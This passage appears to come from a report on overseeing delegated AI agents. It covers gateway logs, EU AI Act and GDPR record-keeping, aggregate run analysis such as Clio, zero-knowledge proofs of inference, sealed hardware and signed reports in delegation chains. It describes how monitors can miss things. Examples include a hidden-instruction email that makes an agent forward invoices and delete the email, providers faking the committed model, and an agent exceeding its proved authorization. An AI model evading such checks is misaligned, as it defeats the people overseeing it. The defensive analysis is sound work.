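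In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's, according to its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* reports that the survey had 228 respondents from IT and security. The 68% figure reflects respondents' impressions of their own companies, which nobody tested by asking a company to trace a particular action.

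A shared standard would make gateways easier to introduce. The Model Context Protocol is an obvious place for one, since many agents already reach their tools through it. WorkOS (2026), a software vendor, notes that the protocol has no standard audit trail and does not define how gateways should behave. The protocol's August 2026 roadmap made agent identity one of five priorities. That work would help a company establish which agent acted, but the company would still need a delegation identifier to tell the agent's tasks apart.

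On the five dimensions, a gateway allows process-level monitoring of a black-box agent, because it records each tool call but not the agent's reasoning. Its observability falls between direct and indirect, since the record comes from neither the agent's messages nor the effects of its work. On privacy, it shows the delegator more than a cryptographic proof would and much less than full disclosure. On topology, it can cover more than one link without relying on intermediate agents' reports, if the agents further down the chain use the same gateway or one that passes on the identifiers. An outside supplier's agent will often do neither, and the company's record then stops where the work left its systems.

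## Agent logs and personal data: European law and aggregate monitoring

The logs a company uses to check its agent also contain information about the people the agent deals with. Suppose an online shop has an agent answer its email, and the agent's log stores the full text of every message. A customer writes that a late delivery made her miss several doses of her medicine. The log now holds a second copy of this health information, which remains even if the shop deletes her email from the inbox.

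Two European laws affect this log, and a company may have to obey both. The AI Act requires certain AI systems to keep records, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations may record about people.

### Which systems must keep logs

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. An agent that answers questions about deliveries would normally not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also sorted job applications that arrive in the same inbox.

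A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The records must help people recognise when the system may present a risk and support monitoring by both the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it. The article lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

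For other systems, the supplier has to work out which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output. Engineers can use the log to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to notice changes in the system's behaviour over time.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Each must retain the logs it controls. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists this duty for providers, and Article 19 of the Act requires them to keep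 the logs for at least six months.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers and adds that they must monitor how the system operates, so keeping a log that nobody reads would not be enough. If the shop had reason to think its agent presented a risk, for example by rejecting applicants unfairly, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the agent. The shop would also have to tell applicants that it was using the system.

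An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent already in use to sort job applications could therefore be exempt from the logging duty for years if its design stayed the same. But providers often replace the language model inside an agent, so the exemption will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

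### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR already applies to the shop's agent, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Its main duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and has some duties of its own. The shop is the controller and the software company is usually a processor. If the software company used customers' emails to train its own models, it would generally become a controller for that use.

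| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | Nearly all use of personal data by organisations |
| Who has duties | Provider and deployer | Controller and, to a lesser extent, processor |
| What to record | Events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | Only personal data that a stated purpose requires and a legal basis permits |
| How long to keep it | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No longer than the purpose requires |
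| Design | The system must be able to log events automatically | The system and its default settings must protect personal data |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | May 2018 |

A legal basis is a reason the GDPR accepts for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Health data also needs an exception, because the GDPR otherwise prohibits its use. The shop may have a good reason to read the customer's email about her medicine, but it needs a separate reason to copy the text into a log.

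The two laws don't contradict each other. The AI Act requires a record of events, which need not include the full text of every email, and its six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The difficulty is deciding how much detail to keep. Suppose a rejected applicant believes that the agent marked her down for mentioning a pregnancy. A log of only the time and the result can't settle this, but her application and the agent's reasons might. The shop therefore has a reason to keep them, but it must be able to justify keeping them for every applicant and must delete them when the reason no longer holds. The period in which an applicant can bring a claim would be a sensible guide to how long that is.

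In the United States, the federal health privacy rules known as HIPAA require health care providers, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health data. They must also limit many uses of that data to the minimum necessary. The rules would not cover the shop, even though its customer wrote about her health.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

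*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls activity logs a "shadow memory". They help an organisation trace what an agent did and deter abuse, but they can also amount to excessive surveillance of the people who use the agent. The guidance distinguishes risks from effects that are certain. A log might leak, but recording everything a person writes always affects that person's rights. Encrypting the log makes a leak less harmful but does not reduce the effect of the recording itself.

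If a shop uses one language model to answer customers, sort job applications and book staff travel, the model's log collects personal data from all three tasks. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, advises that a shared component like this record only the source and type of each request. The organisation can then store any content it needs in a separate log for each purpose, with separate rules.

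The same guidance recommends recording the information an agent processed, the sources it consulted and the services it used. It also suggests recording the inputs behind a decision so that the organisation can repeat the decision. This advice is hard to reconcile with collecting as little data as possible, and the AEPD does not set an exact limit. It says the organisation should decide how much to log for each purpose, keep only what traceability and security require, replace names with codes and set expiry dates.

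The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in January that it would monitor agentic AI throughout the year and work with developers to clarify what the law requires. ICO (2026) expects personal agents to pay for goods and help with household finances. The regulator's report on agentic AI warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks, and that agents may use more personal information than a task needs. Neither regulator treats privacy as a reason to leave agents unmonitored, and the ICO lists having no means to monitor or stop an agent's activity as a sign of poor implementation.

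The ICO's report contains early views and, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes, is not meant as formal guidance. Its most useful finding for a delegator is that an agent's design, including which data and tools it can reach, affects how the law applies. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes from this that companies should restrict an agent's access to what its tasks need. An agent that can open only the current email thread can't copy ten years of correspondence into a log. Tasks that need a lot of background are harder to protect this way, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving less trusted agents only tasks that need little context.

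### A log for the email agent

The shop could apply these principles to each field in its log. The choices below are one reasonable way to do this, and a lawyer might adjust them.

| Possible entry | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time, agent version and task number | Keep | Shows when the agent acted and on which task |
| Action, such as "sent reply" or "refunded €40" | Keep | Shows whether the agent stayed within its authority |
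| Customer's name and address | Replace with a code | Links the actions in one case without naming the customer |
| Name of the employee responsible for the case | Replace with a code | Makes it harder to use the log to assess staff |
| Recipient of a reply | Replace with a code | Shows whether the reply went to the person who wrote |
| Text of the message and attachments | Drop, but keep a link to the original email | Avoids a second copy |
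| Agent's reasoning text | Drop, except in flagged runs | Often repeats what the customer wrote |
| Passwords and card numbers | Always drop | Nobody needs them to check the agent's work |

Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymisation. The GDPR still treats the result as personal data, because anyone with the key that matches codes to names can identify the people. The shop needs that key, for example when a customer asks what the log contains about her. It should store the key separately and let only a few employees use it, preferably with a colleague's approval. The system should record each use. The support manager can work with totals, such as the number of refunds per week, and doesn't need access to individual records.

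Suppose the agent handles 500 emails a day. If the shop kept the full text for six months, the log would hold about 90,000 messages. If it copied the text only for the 2% of runs that an automatic check flags, and deleted each copy after 30 days, the log would hold about 300 at any time. The coded records could stay for six months, which would also meet the AI Act's minimum if the agent were high-risk. A flagged case that turned into a dispute would need an exception to the 30-day limit.

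This log would still show many errors. If the agent sent one customer's refund details to another, the sender's and recipient's codes would differ. But if the agent overlooked the missed medicine and sent a standard apology, every entry would look normal, and an employee would have to follow the link and read the email to find the mistake.

An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to forward invoices to an outsider and then delete that email. The log would show a message to an unfamiliar recipient, but its link to the deleted email would no longer work, so the shop could not see what had caused the message. The shop can keep such emails available by not letting the agent delete emails permanently. The AEPD gives permanent deletion as an example of an action that should need human approval.

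### Trade secrets

A delegatee may also want to withhold its work to protect trade secrets. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. In the earlier sales example, the analysis company might refuse to show its intermediate tables, even with every name removed, because they would reveal how it weighs its benchmark figures. Its prompts might also be trade secrets.

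Pseudonymisation doesn't help here because the valuable part is the method. The delegator also learns very little from the refusal, since a company that did careful work and one that skipped half the records may both prefer to keep their tables private.

The delegator can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or the two sides can choose an independent auditor who inspects the tables and reports only whether the work met the agreed standard. The delegator could also include made-up sales records with a known answer. This test reveals nothing about the method, but it covers only the cases the delegator thought of, and the agent might recognise the records as fake.

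Regulators can demand more access than customers can. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the AI Act, can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can copy their records during an inspection. A company under investigation may see the AI Office's file, but the rules protect other companies' business secrets in it. A customer has only the access its contract provides, so a customer that wants to see intermediate work needs to ask for it before signing.

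### Summaries of many runs

A company may not need to look at individual runs to learn how its agents behave. Anthropic described a way of studying many conversations together in December 2024, in a paper on a system called Clio. It was built for conversations with the chatbot Claude, but the same steps could work on an agent's runs:

1. A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software can supply others, such as the number of turns.
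2. The system converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The system removes groups that contain too few users or conversations.
5. A language model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person.

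The shop's manager might then see the heading "late deliveries" and, below it, a group of 800 runs described as "customers request refunds for late medical products". The run involving the customer who missed her medicine is one of the 800. If it were the only run of its kind, the minimum group size would keep it out of the results.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what a large set of conversations is about. However, the test didn't measure how well Clio would find an uncommon failure, and real conversations are messier than artificial ones.

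Grouping can also reveal things that no single conversation shows. Anthropic reported that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The individual conversations did not break Anthropic's rules, but many accounts were using similar prompts. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that bias in hiring agents may be hard to identify without looking at their use across many companies. But checking for bias may require sensitive data, because the shop can't compare how its agent treats men and women without knowing which applicants are men and which are women.

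Clio mainly provides privacy from other people. Anthropic's analysts see summaries, but a language model still reads the conversations. In Europe, a company that analyzed its customers' emails this way would need a legal basis for doing so, even if the final summaries identified nobody.

Anthropic has continued to use this kind of analysis, and its 2026 study of agent autonomy relied on the company's privacy-preserving tool.

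### Watching how agents work together

Anthropic applied a similar idea to Claude's research feature, which it described in June 2025. A lead agent plans a search and gives parts of it to sub-agents that work in parallel. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were using poor search terms, choosing bad sources or running into broken tools. Anthropic added full tracing to find the causes. It also began monitoring the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations.

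Some early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Counting the sub-agents per request would expose this fault, whatever the user had asked about. Similarly, a rise in repeated searches might point to a broken tool, and many messages between agents with few results might mean that the agents are distracting each other.

Anthropic said this monitoring helped it diagnose failures and discover unexpected behaviour, but gave no figures for how many failures the method caught or missed. Quality is also hard to judge from structure, because a lead agent that receives three well-formed but false answers from three sub-agents looks the same as one that receives three true answers.

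### The rare bad run

Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs and in one of them sends a list of customers to a stranger. A system like Clio might place this run in a group of 2,000 about customer enquiries, and the group's summary wouldn't mention a single case. If the run were unusual enough to form its own group, the system would remove it for falling below the minimum group size, a rule that protects customers with unusual complaints.

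Simple counts have a similar weakness. If the agent normally writes to someone outside the customer list in 2% of runs, the shop should expect about 2,000 such emails in 100,000 runs. Chance alone can easily move that number up or down by about 90. The shop can't detect one extra email from the count, but it will probably notice if a new version of the agent sends 300 more. Aggregates are good at showing that a change has made an agent worse, which is often what the engineers who maintain it need to know.

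Catching a single leak requires checking every run. The check could be a rule that flags any attachment sent to an unknown address, or a model that reads each run, as OpenAI's monitor does. Such a rule can work with a gateway's metadata alone. A model that reads everything may find more, but it processes much more personal data, so the shop would have to explain why a rule was not enough. In most shops, I expect a rule and the aggregates to be enough for email about late parcels.

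Of the five dimensions, the law affects privacy the most. The coded log and the aggregates fall between full disclosure and cryptographic monitoring, because the shop sees actions and totals and opens the underlying text only in selected cases. The target is process-level, and observability is direct because the log comes from the agent's own software. The agent is a black box except in flagged runs, where the shop also keeps the reasoning text. In topology, the shop watches only its own agent, but the AEPD expects it, as controller, to document where the data goes and which other companies receive it, even if it never sees how their agents do the work.

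## Proving a computation correct without showing the data

An independent auditor can check work that a company won't show its customer, but the customer then has to trust the auditor. Cryptographic monitoring is meant to replace the auditor with a mathematical proof that the delegatee ran an agreed computation on particular data.

For an AI agent, the obvious computation to prove is inference, or running a trained model to get an output. A customer who pays for an agent built on a particular model can't tell from the answers which model produced them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, storing its numbers less precisely or cutting the reasoning short. The provider may also have an honest reason for secrecy, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are valuable. In November, Anthropic's *Progress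 on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a research prototype meant to settle the customer's doubt while keeping the weights secret.

### What a zero-knowledge proof is

Suppose Ana has a red pen and a green pen that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben holds one pen in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the pens or doesn't. He then shows her the pens again, and she says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the pens were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and she would get all 20 answers right about once in a million attempts. If she does get them all right, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which pen is red.

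This game has the three properties that *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) requires of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, except with a tiny probability. Zero-knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

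Ana and Ben have to meet, but a computer can produce a proof on its own by taking the random challenges from a hash function. The function turns the computer's earlier messages into a short number that the computer can't predict or easily steer. The proof is a file that anyone can check later. If the file is also small and quick to check compared with the computation, it is called a zk-SNARK.

### From a neural network to a proof

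The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that doesn't reveal the weights and that different weights would not match. The provider can commit to secret inputs in the same way, such as the benchmark records in the sales example. A prompt that the customer wrote doesn't need to be hidden from the customer.

The second step turns the computation into equations. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products, so one equation might be 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, FlashProve looks up the answers in fixed tables. Sable, another new system, does the same (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*).

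The equations need whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Rounding can make the result depend on the order in which the hardware adds these numbers. Both systems therefore replace the model with an integer version that always gives the same result for the same input.

Proof systems also use clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a large prime. If the prime is 31, then 26 and 57 count as the same number, so a dishonest provider could give 57 as the answer to the sum above and still satisfy the equation. Sable prevents this by using a prime of about two billion and adding limits that keep both sides of every equation below it.

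In the third step, the provider generates a proof that its hidden numbers satisfy all the equations. Checking every equation separately would take at least as long as running the model, so proof systems rely on random tests. Matrix multiplication shows how such a test works. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5), and somebody claims that their product *C* has rows (4, 10) and (10, 21). The last number should be 20. The verifier picks a random list *r*, such as (3, 7), and checks whether

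*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

The left side is (82, 170) and the right side is (82, 177), so the claim is false. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns takes 125 billion multiplications by the usual method, while this test takes 75 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong product passes less than once in a billion tries.

The verifier in this example can see the matrices. Sable uses a related method, sumcheck, in which the verifier needs only a few values that the provider shows match the commitment. FlashProve also keeps the proof from revealing anything about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) commits to the values that pass between the model's layers, so different machines can prove different layers at the same time. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

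Finally, the customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. The customer can do this on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

### What exactly the proof establishes

Call the weights *W*, the published commitment *C*, the prompt *x*, the output *y* and the agreed integer computation *F*. The provider proves that it knows weights *W* for which

Commit(*W*) = *C* and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*

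In FlashProve's default mode, *y* is a single token. The proof then shows that the provider knows weights that match the commitment, and that with these weights the agreed integer model ranks this token highest after the given text.

That is a much weaker claim than "our best model wrote this reply". Solberg explains that an optional mode checks every token of a reply, but with a looser test than whether each token ranked highest. FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that many services use, and it accepts a reply that somebody cut short as a valid shorter reply. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the rule for when to stop.

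The commitment also has to belong to the right model. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to weights that look like a large model's but are mostly zeros or simple patterns. The proof is still valid, even though the computation takes little work. So a customer needs someone, such as an evaluator who tested the model, to confirm what the commitment stands for. If the model's weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment and check that it matches.

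### What proofs cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove inference with a model of 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran a later public version of zkLLM's code and needed about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, nearly twice as long, though it used a different GPU and artificial weights. In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues described a system in *zkGPT* that proved inference with GPT-2, a far smaller model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

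FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. In the next table, the zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures come from Solberg.

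| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Length of text | not given | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | about 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | about 141 MB |
| Verification time | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
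| Slowdown | not given | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The nine seconds are one request's share of a batch. At about 110 tokens per second, a full batch takes nearly four minutes, and a customer may have to wait that long for the proof. The provider also spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then lasts for roughly 16 million requests.

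The two slowdowns have different baselines, so they don't show which system is faster. FlashProve's is relative to the speed at which a standard inference engine reads a prompt, which usually takes less computing per token than writing a reply. Sable's is relative to its own integer engine. Both figures still show that a proof takes dozens of times as much computing as the work it covers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up, Attestable, also claimed in August to have made such proofs practical, though the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

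Proving a single answer may be worth the cost, which Solberg puts at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But an agent calls its model many times, often with a long history of earlier steps. Sable needs 398 seconds to produce a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens. If an agent made 100 calls of that length and each had its own proof, the proving would take about 11 hours and cost roughly $28 at the same rate.

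The prover in FlashProve-Next, a project by the independent researcher Song that is separate from Anthropic's, takes about 103 times as long as the model took to answer. To reduce this overhead, Song suggests that a provider commit to every reply but prove only about 1% of them. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1,000 replies, a random 1% check would miss all of them about once in 23,000 times. For 100 replies, it would miss all of them 37% of the time. Sampling can therefore discourage large-scale cheating, but it is poor protection for a single important decision.

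A system can also prove only part of the computation behind each reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to a model with 70 billion parameters. According to Song, it proved 5 of the computation's 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds and did not hide the weights. The system picks three of the blocks at random, so a provider that faked half of the blocks eligible for random selection would escape detection about one time in eight. The provider must not be able to influence the selection, or it could repeat it until it missed the faked blocks.

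### The proved model and the model in use

A provider can't simply add FlashProve to its existing service, because the integer model and the ordinary one give different answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top choice at every token.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, if the differences were independent, the two models would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times. A failed match therefore doesn't show whether the provider cheated. To offer proofs, the provider has to serve the integer model itself or accept a looser test, which also makes it easier for another model's tokens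 to pass.

An integer model can answer nearly as well as the original. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a different measure, predicting text, the integer version of Qwen2.5 was noticeably worse than the original. FlashProve-Next avoids substituting an integer model by checking the ordinary floating-point computation and allowing for rounding. The tradeoff is that, under its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass.

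The customer must also trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. Most customers would use a faster C++ verifier, which gave the same results as the Lean one on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. An error in the verifier could make it accept false proofs, so it is more dangerous for customers than an error in the software that generates proofs. An error in that software could leak weights or make honest proofs fail, but a correct verifier would still reject false proofs.

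FlashProve remains a prototype, described in its code repository as an unmaintained research artifact. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to add it to its commercial services.

### Four alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs

With homomorphic encryption, a delegatee computes on data it cannot read. The delegator could encrypt its sales figures, have the delegatee add up the encrypted values, and decrypt the total. In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. For example, three shops can work out their combined sales this way. A shop that sold 50 units splits this number into three random parts, such as 20, 45 and −15. It keeps one part and gives one to each of the other shops, which do the same with their own numbers. Each shop then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to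 the combined sales, but no shop has shown its own figure.

Both methods are much slower than ordinary computation for a language model, and encrypting data does not show that anyone ran the agreed function. A delegatee that skips half the encrypted sales figures still returns a number, which the delegator may believe. Some forms of multi-party computation detect such cheating, but they take more work. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, argue that a provider that already runs a model on hidden data can add verification with little extra work. Secrecy might help because the delegator can mix in test cases with known answers, and a delegatee that can't read the data can't give them special treatment.

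Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps the data and the program hidden even from whoever runs the machine. In a procedure called remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the delegator compares it with the fingerprint of the software both sides agreed on. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents such tools for protecting model weights and users' data.

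The ordinary model can run inside the protected area, so nobody needs an integer version. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which this protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. The delegator has to trust the chip's maker, internal software and resistance to physical attack. Sealed hardware has another advantage for agents, because the signed fingerprint can cover the program that assembles prompts and calls tools as well as the model.

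Refereed delegation gives the same computation to two or more parties. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step on which they disagree and repeats only that step. The referee can find it by binary search over the parties' intermediate states, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. Honest parties must get identical results at every step, or the referee would find disagreements where nobody had cheated. Verde, a system from 2025, therefore fixes how the hardware does its arithmetic, which slows inference on one GPU by 58% to 98%, according to Song. Refereed delegation requires at least one honest party, and every party needs the weights and the data.

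| Method | What stays secret | What the delegator must trust | Cost | Does it show that the agreed computation ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The delegatee's weights and data | The mathematics and the verifying software | Dozens of times the original computation | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | The delegator's data | The delegatee | Very high for a language model | No |
| Multi-party computation | Each party's data | That not too many parties work together | High, with a lot of communication | Only in stronger forms |
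| Sealed hardware | Data and weights, from whoever runs the machine | The chip's maker and security | About 3% to 15% of output on an H100 | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Refereed delegation | Nothing, from the parties that compute | That one party is honest | At least twice the work, plus slower arithmetic | Yes, if one party is honest |

Sealed hardware is probably the practical choice for most delegators who need secrecy, because the other methods that keep data secret take much more computing. A proof is worth the extra computing when the parties can't agree on a chip maker to trust, or when many people need to check the same result long afterwards.

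### How much of this is monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues write that a delegator can check a zero-knowledge proof instantly and be certain of the outcome without seeing the data. A seventeen-second check is close enough to instant for most purposes. But the delegator can be certain only of the statement the provider proved, and delegators usually care about more than that.

A deeper problem with the homomorphic encryption that Tomašev and colleagues suggest is that it protects the data from the wrong party. The delegatee would run an agreed monitoring function on its encrypted intermediate state and send the result to the delegator, who alone can decrypt it. This hides the data from the delegatee, but they set out to help a delegatee that must hide its own data from the delegator. A delegatee that can read its own data could run the function without encryption and send only the result, and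 the delegator would have the same grounds for believing it. The delegator would still lack evidence that the delegatee ran the right function on the right data, which requires a proof or sealed hardware.

A correct computation can also rest on false data. The company in the sales example could commit to benchmark figures that are two years out of date, and a proof would show only that the model had processed those figures. Committing to the figures before the job at least prevents the company from choosing them afterwards to suit the answer. If the source had signed the figures, the proof could also cover the signature, and the customer would know where the figures came from.

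A proof also does not show whether the agent's judgement was sound. In the sales example, a proof of inference would confirm only that the agreed model had written the instruction to drop the refunds. The customer would learn more from a proof that the report's totals include every record, which would also be far easier to produce because the calculation is a simple sum. Proofs are most useful for monitoring when the delegator can write what it wants to check as a short program. Tomašev and colleagues give this kind of example, in which the proof covers a specific property of a result.

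Agents are harder to cover because they act through tools. When an agent reads a web page or queries a database, the result becomes part of the next prompt, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of such results from what FlashProve-Next protects. If a page contains a hidden instruction to send out customer data, a proof shows only that the model's response to that page was computed correctly from its weights. A proof that the model wrote a command also doesn't show that the command ran, or that no other program ran alongside it. To check what ran, the delegator needs a record from the tools' side, such as a gateway's log.

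Proofs help more with adverse selection, where a delegatee's qualities are hidden before it gets the job. Testing an agent in advance helps only if the same model later does the work. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, singles out proving which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether the model in use is the one that evaluators examined. Developers also have reason to want it, since it would help them notice if an insider had tampered with the model.

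OpenAI's customers have to rely on a monitor that reads reasoning they can't see. In principle, OpenAI could prove that an agreed monitoring model had read a committed transcript and raised no alarm, without showing the transcript. It would also have to prove that the transcript was genuine, for example by proving that the agent's model had produced the reasoning in it. The customer would then know that the monitor had run, but not how much it misses.

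### Proving that an agent may act

Proving that an agent has permission to act is a much smaller task than proving a model's output. *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, July 2026) proposes that an agent attach to each request a proof that it satisfies the applicable policy. Knowing who the agent is, or that a user has given it authority, is not enough to show this. For example, a purchasing agent may have authority to order supplies but be forbidden to place a particular order.

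Suppose the agent wants to order €800 of paper, and the policy allows orders below a credit limit that the company keeps confidential. The party that checks the request, called the gateway, receives a public statement with six parts:

*x* = (*id*, *h*ᵩ, *h*꜀, *pid*, *n*, *t*)

Here *id* identifies the agent, *h*ᵩ is a fingerprint of the request, *h*꜀ is a fingerprint of the circumstances (such as the level of risk), and *pid* identifies the exact version of the policy. *n* is a single-use number, and *t* limits how long the request is valid. Both help the gateway reject an old proof if it is resent, provided the gateway keeps a record of the numbers it has accepted. The agent's secret key, the credit limit and the details of the request can stay private. The proof connects all of these, so the agent can't reuse the approval for a different order or under a different policy.

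Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández present the central idea of their proposal as a hypothesis, with a preliminary mathematical model and a list of security properties the system should have. They also built a working proof of concept with Groth16, an established type of zk-SNARK, but it covers only selected parts of the model. For example, it derives the agent's identifier from the agent's secret key without the randomness that the full model uses to hide the key.

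Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave open how to show that the action an agent carries out is the one it proved it was allowed to take. A faulty or compromised agent could prove that it may order €800 of paper, then send the supplier an order for €8,000. A gateway could prevent this by checking that the order matches the fingerprint before forwarding it, but then the order would no longer be private from the gateway. The gateway would also have to be the agent's only way to reach the supplier. Even then, the proof would show only that the policy allowed the order, and somebody else would have to judge whether the company needed the paper.

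FlashProve is the clearest example of the cryptographic option for privacy, one of the five dimensions. Its target is harder to classify, because the proof arrives with the finished output but establishes how the provider computed it. It would not help a delegator step in during the work. Observability is direct, since the provider sends the proof, but the customer need not trust anything else the provider says. The model remains a black box, though the customer can check its identity. In topology, FlashProve covers one link, between a provider and its customer, but the customer can pass the proof on. A delegator further up the chain could then check it without trusting the agents in between, whereas relying on a report signed by those agents would require trusting them.

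## Chains of delegation and signed reports

When an agent passes on part of its task, the original delegator usually has to rely on that agent's report. Suppose the translation agent (B) in the earlier example keeps chapters 1 to 5 of the machine manual and gives chapters 6 to 10 to a subcontractor (C). The publisher's agent (A) wants to know whether C translated the safety warnings correctly, but has dealt only with B.

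### Why A often cannot watch C

Two obstacles are the same as with the chart agent in the sales example: A has no contract with C, and B may want to hide its supplier, for example because A could otherwise hire C directly for less. Tomašev and colleagues add that C may use a different monitoring protocol from A, or may have agreed to report in less detail because B already trusts it. C's data may also have its own privacy terms.

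Their remedy is for B to monitor C, write and sign a summary of C's performance, and include it in the next status update to A. Their sample summary contains the status of the sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A monitors how well B monitors C instead of watching C. An independent third party can certify B's monitoring procedure.

Liability follows the same path. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, which is responsible for its subcontractor's work, and B claims from C. The reports therefore matter less when money can repair the damage, since A hardly needs to know about a clumsy heading that B has corrected at its own expense. They matter more for something like a safety warning, where compensation is a poor substitute for getting it right. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept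 full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

### What a signature proves

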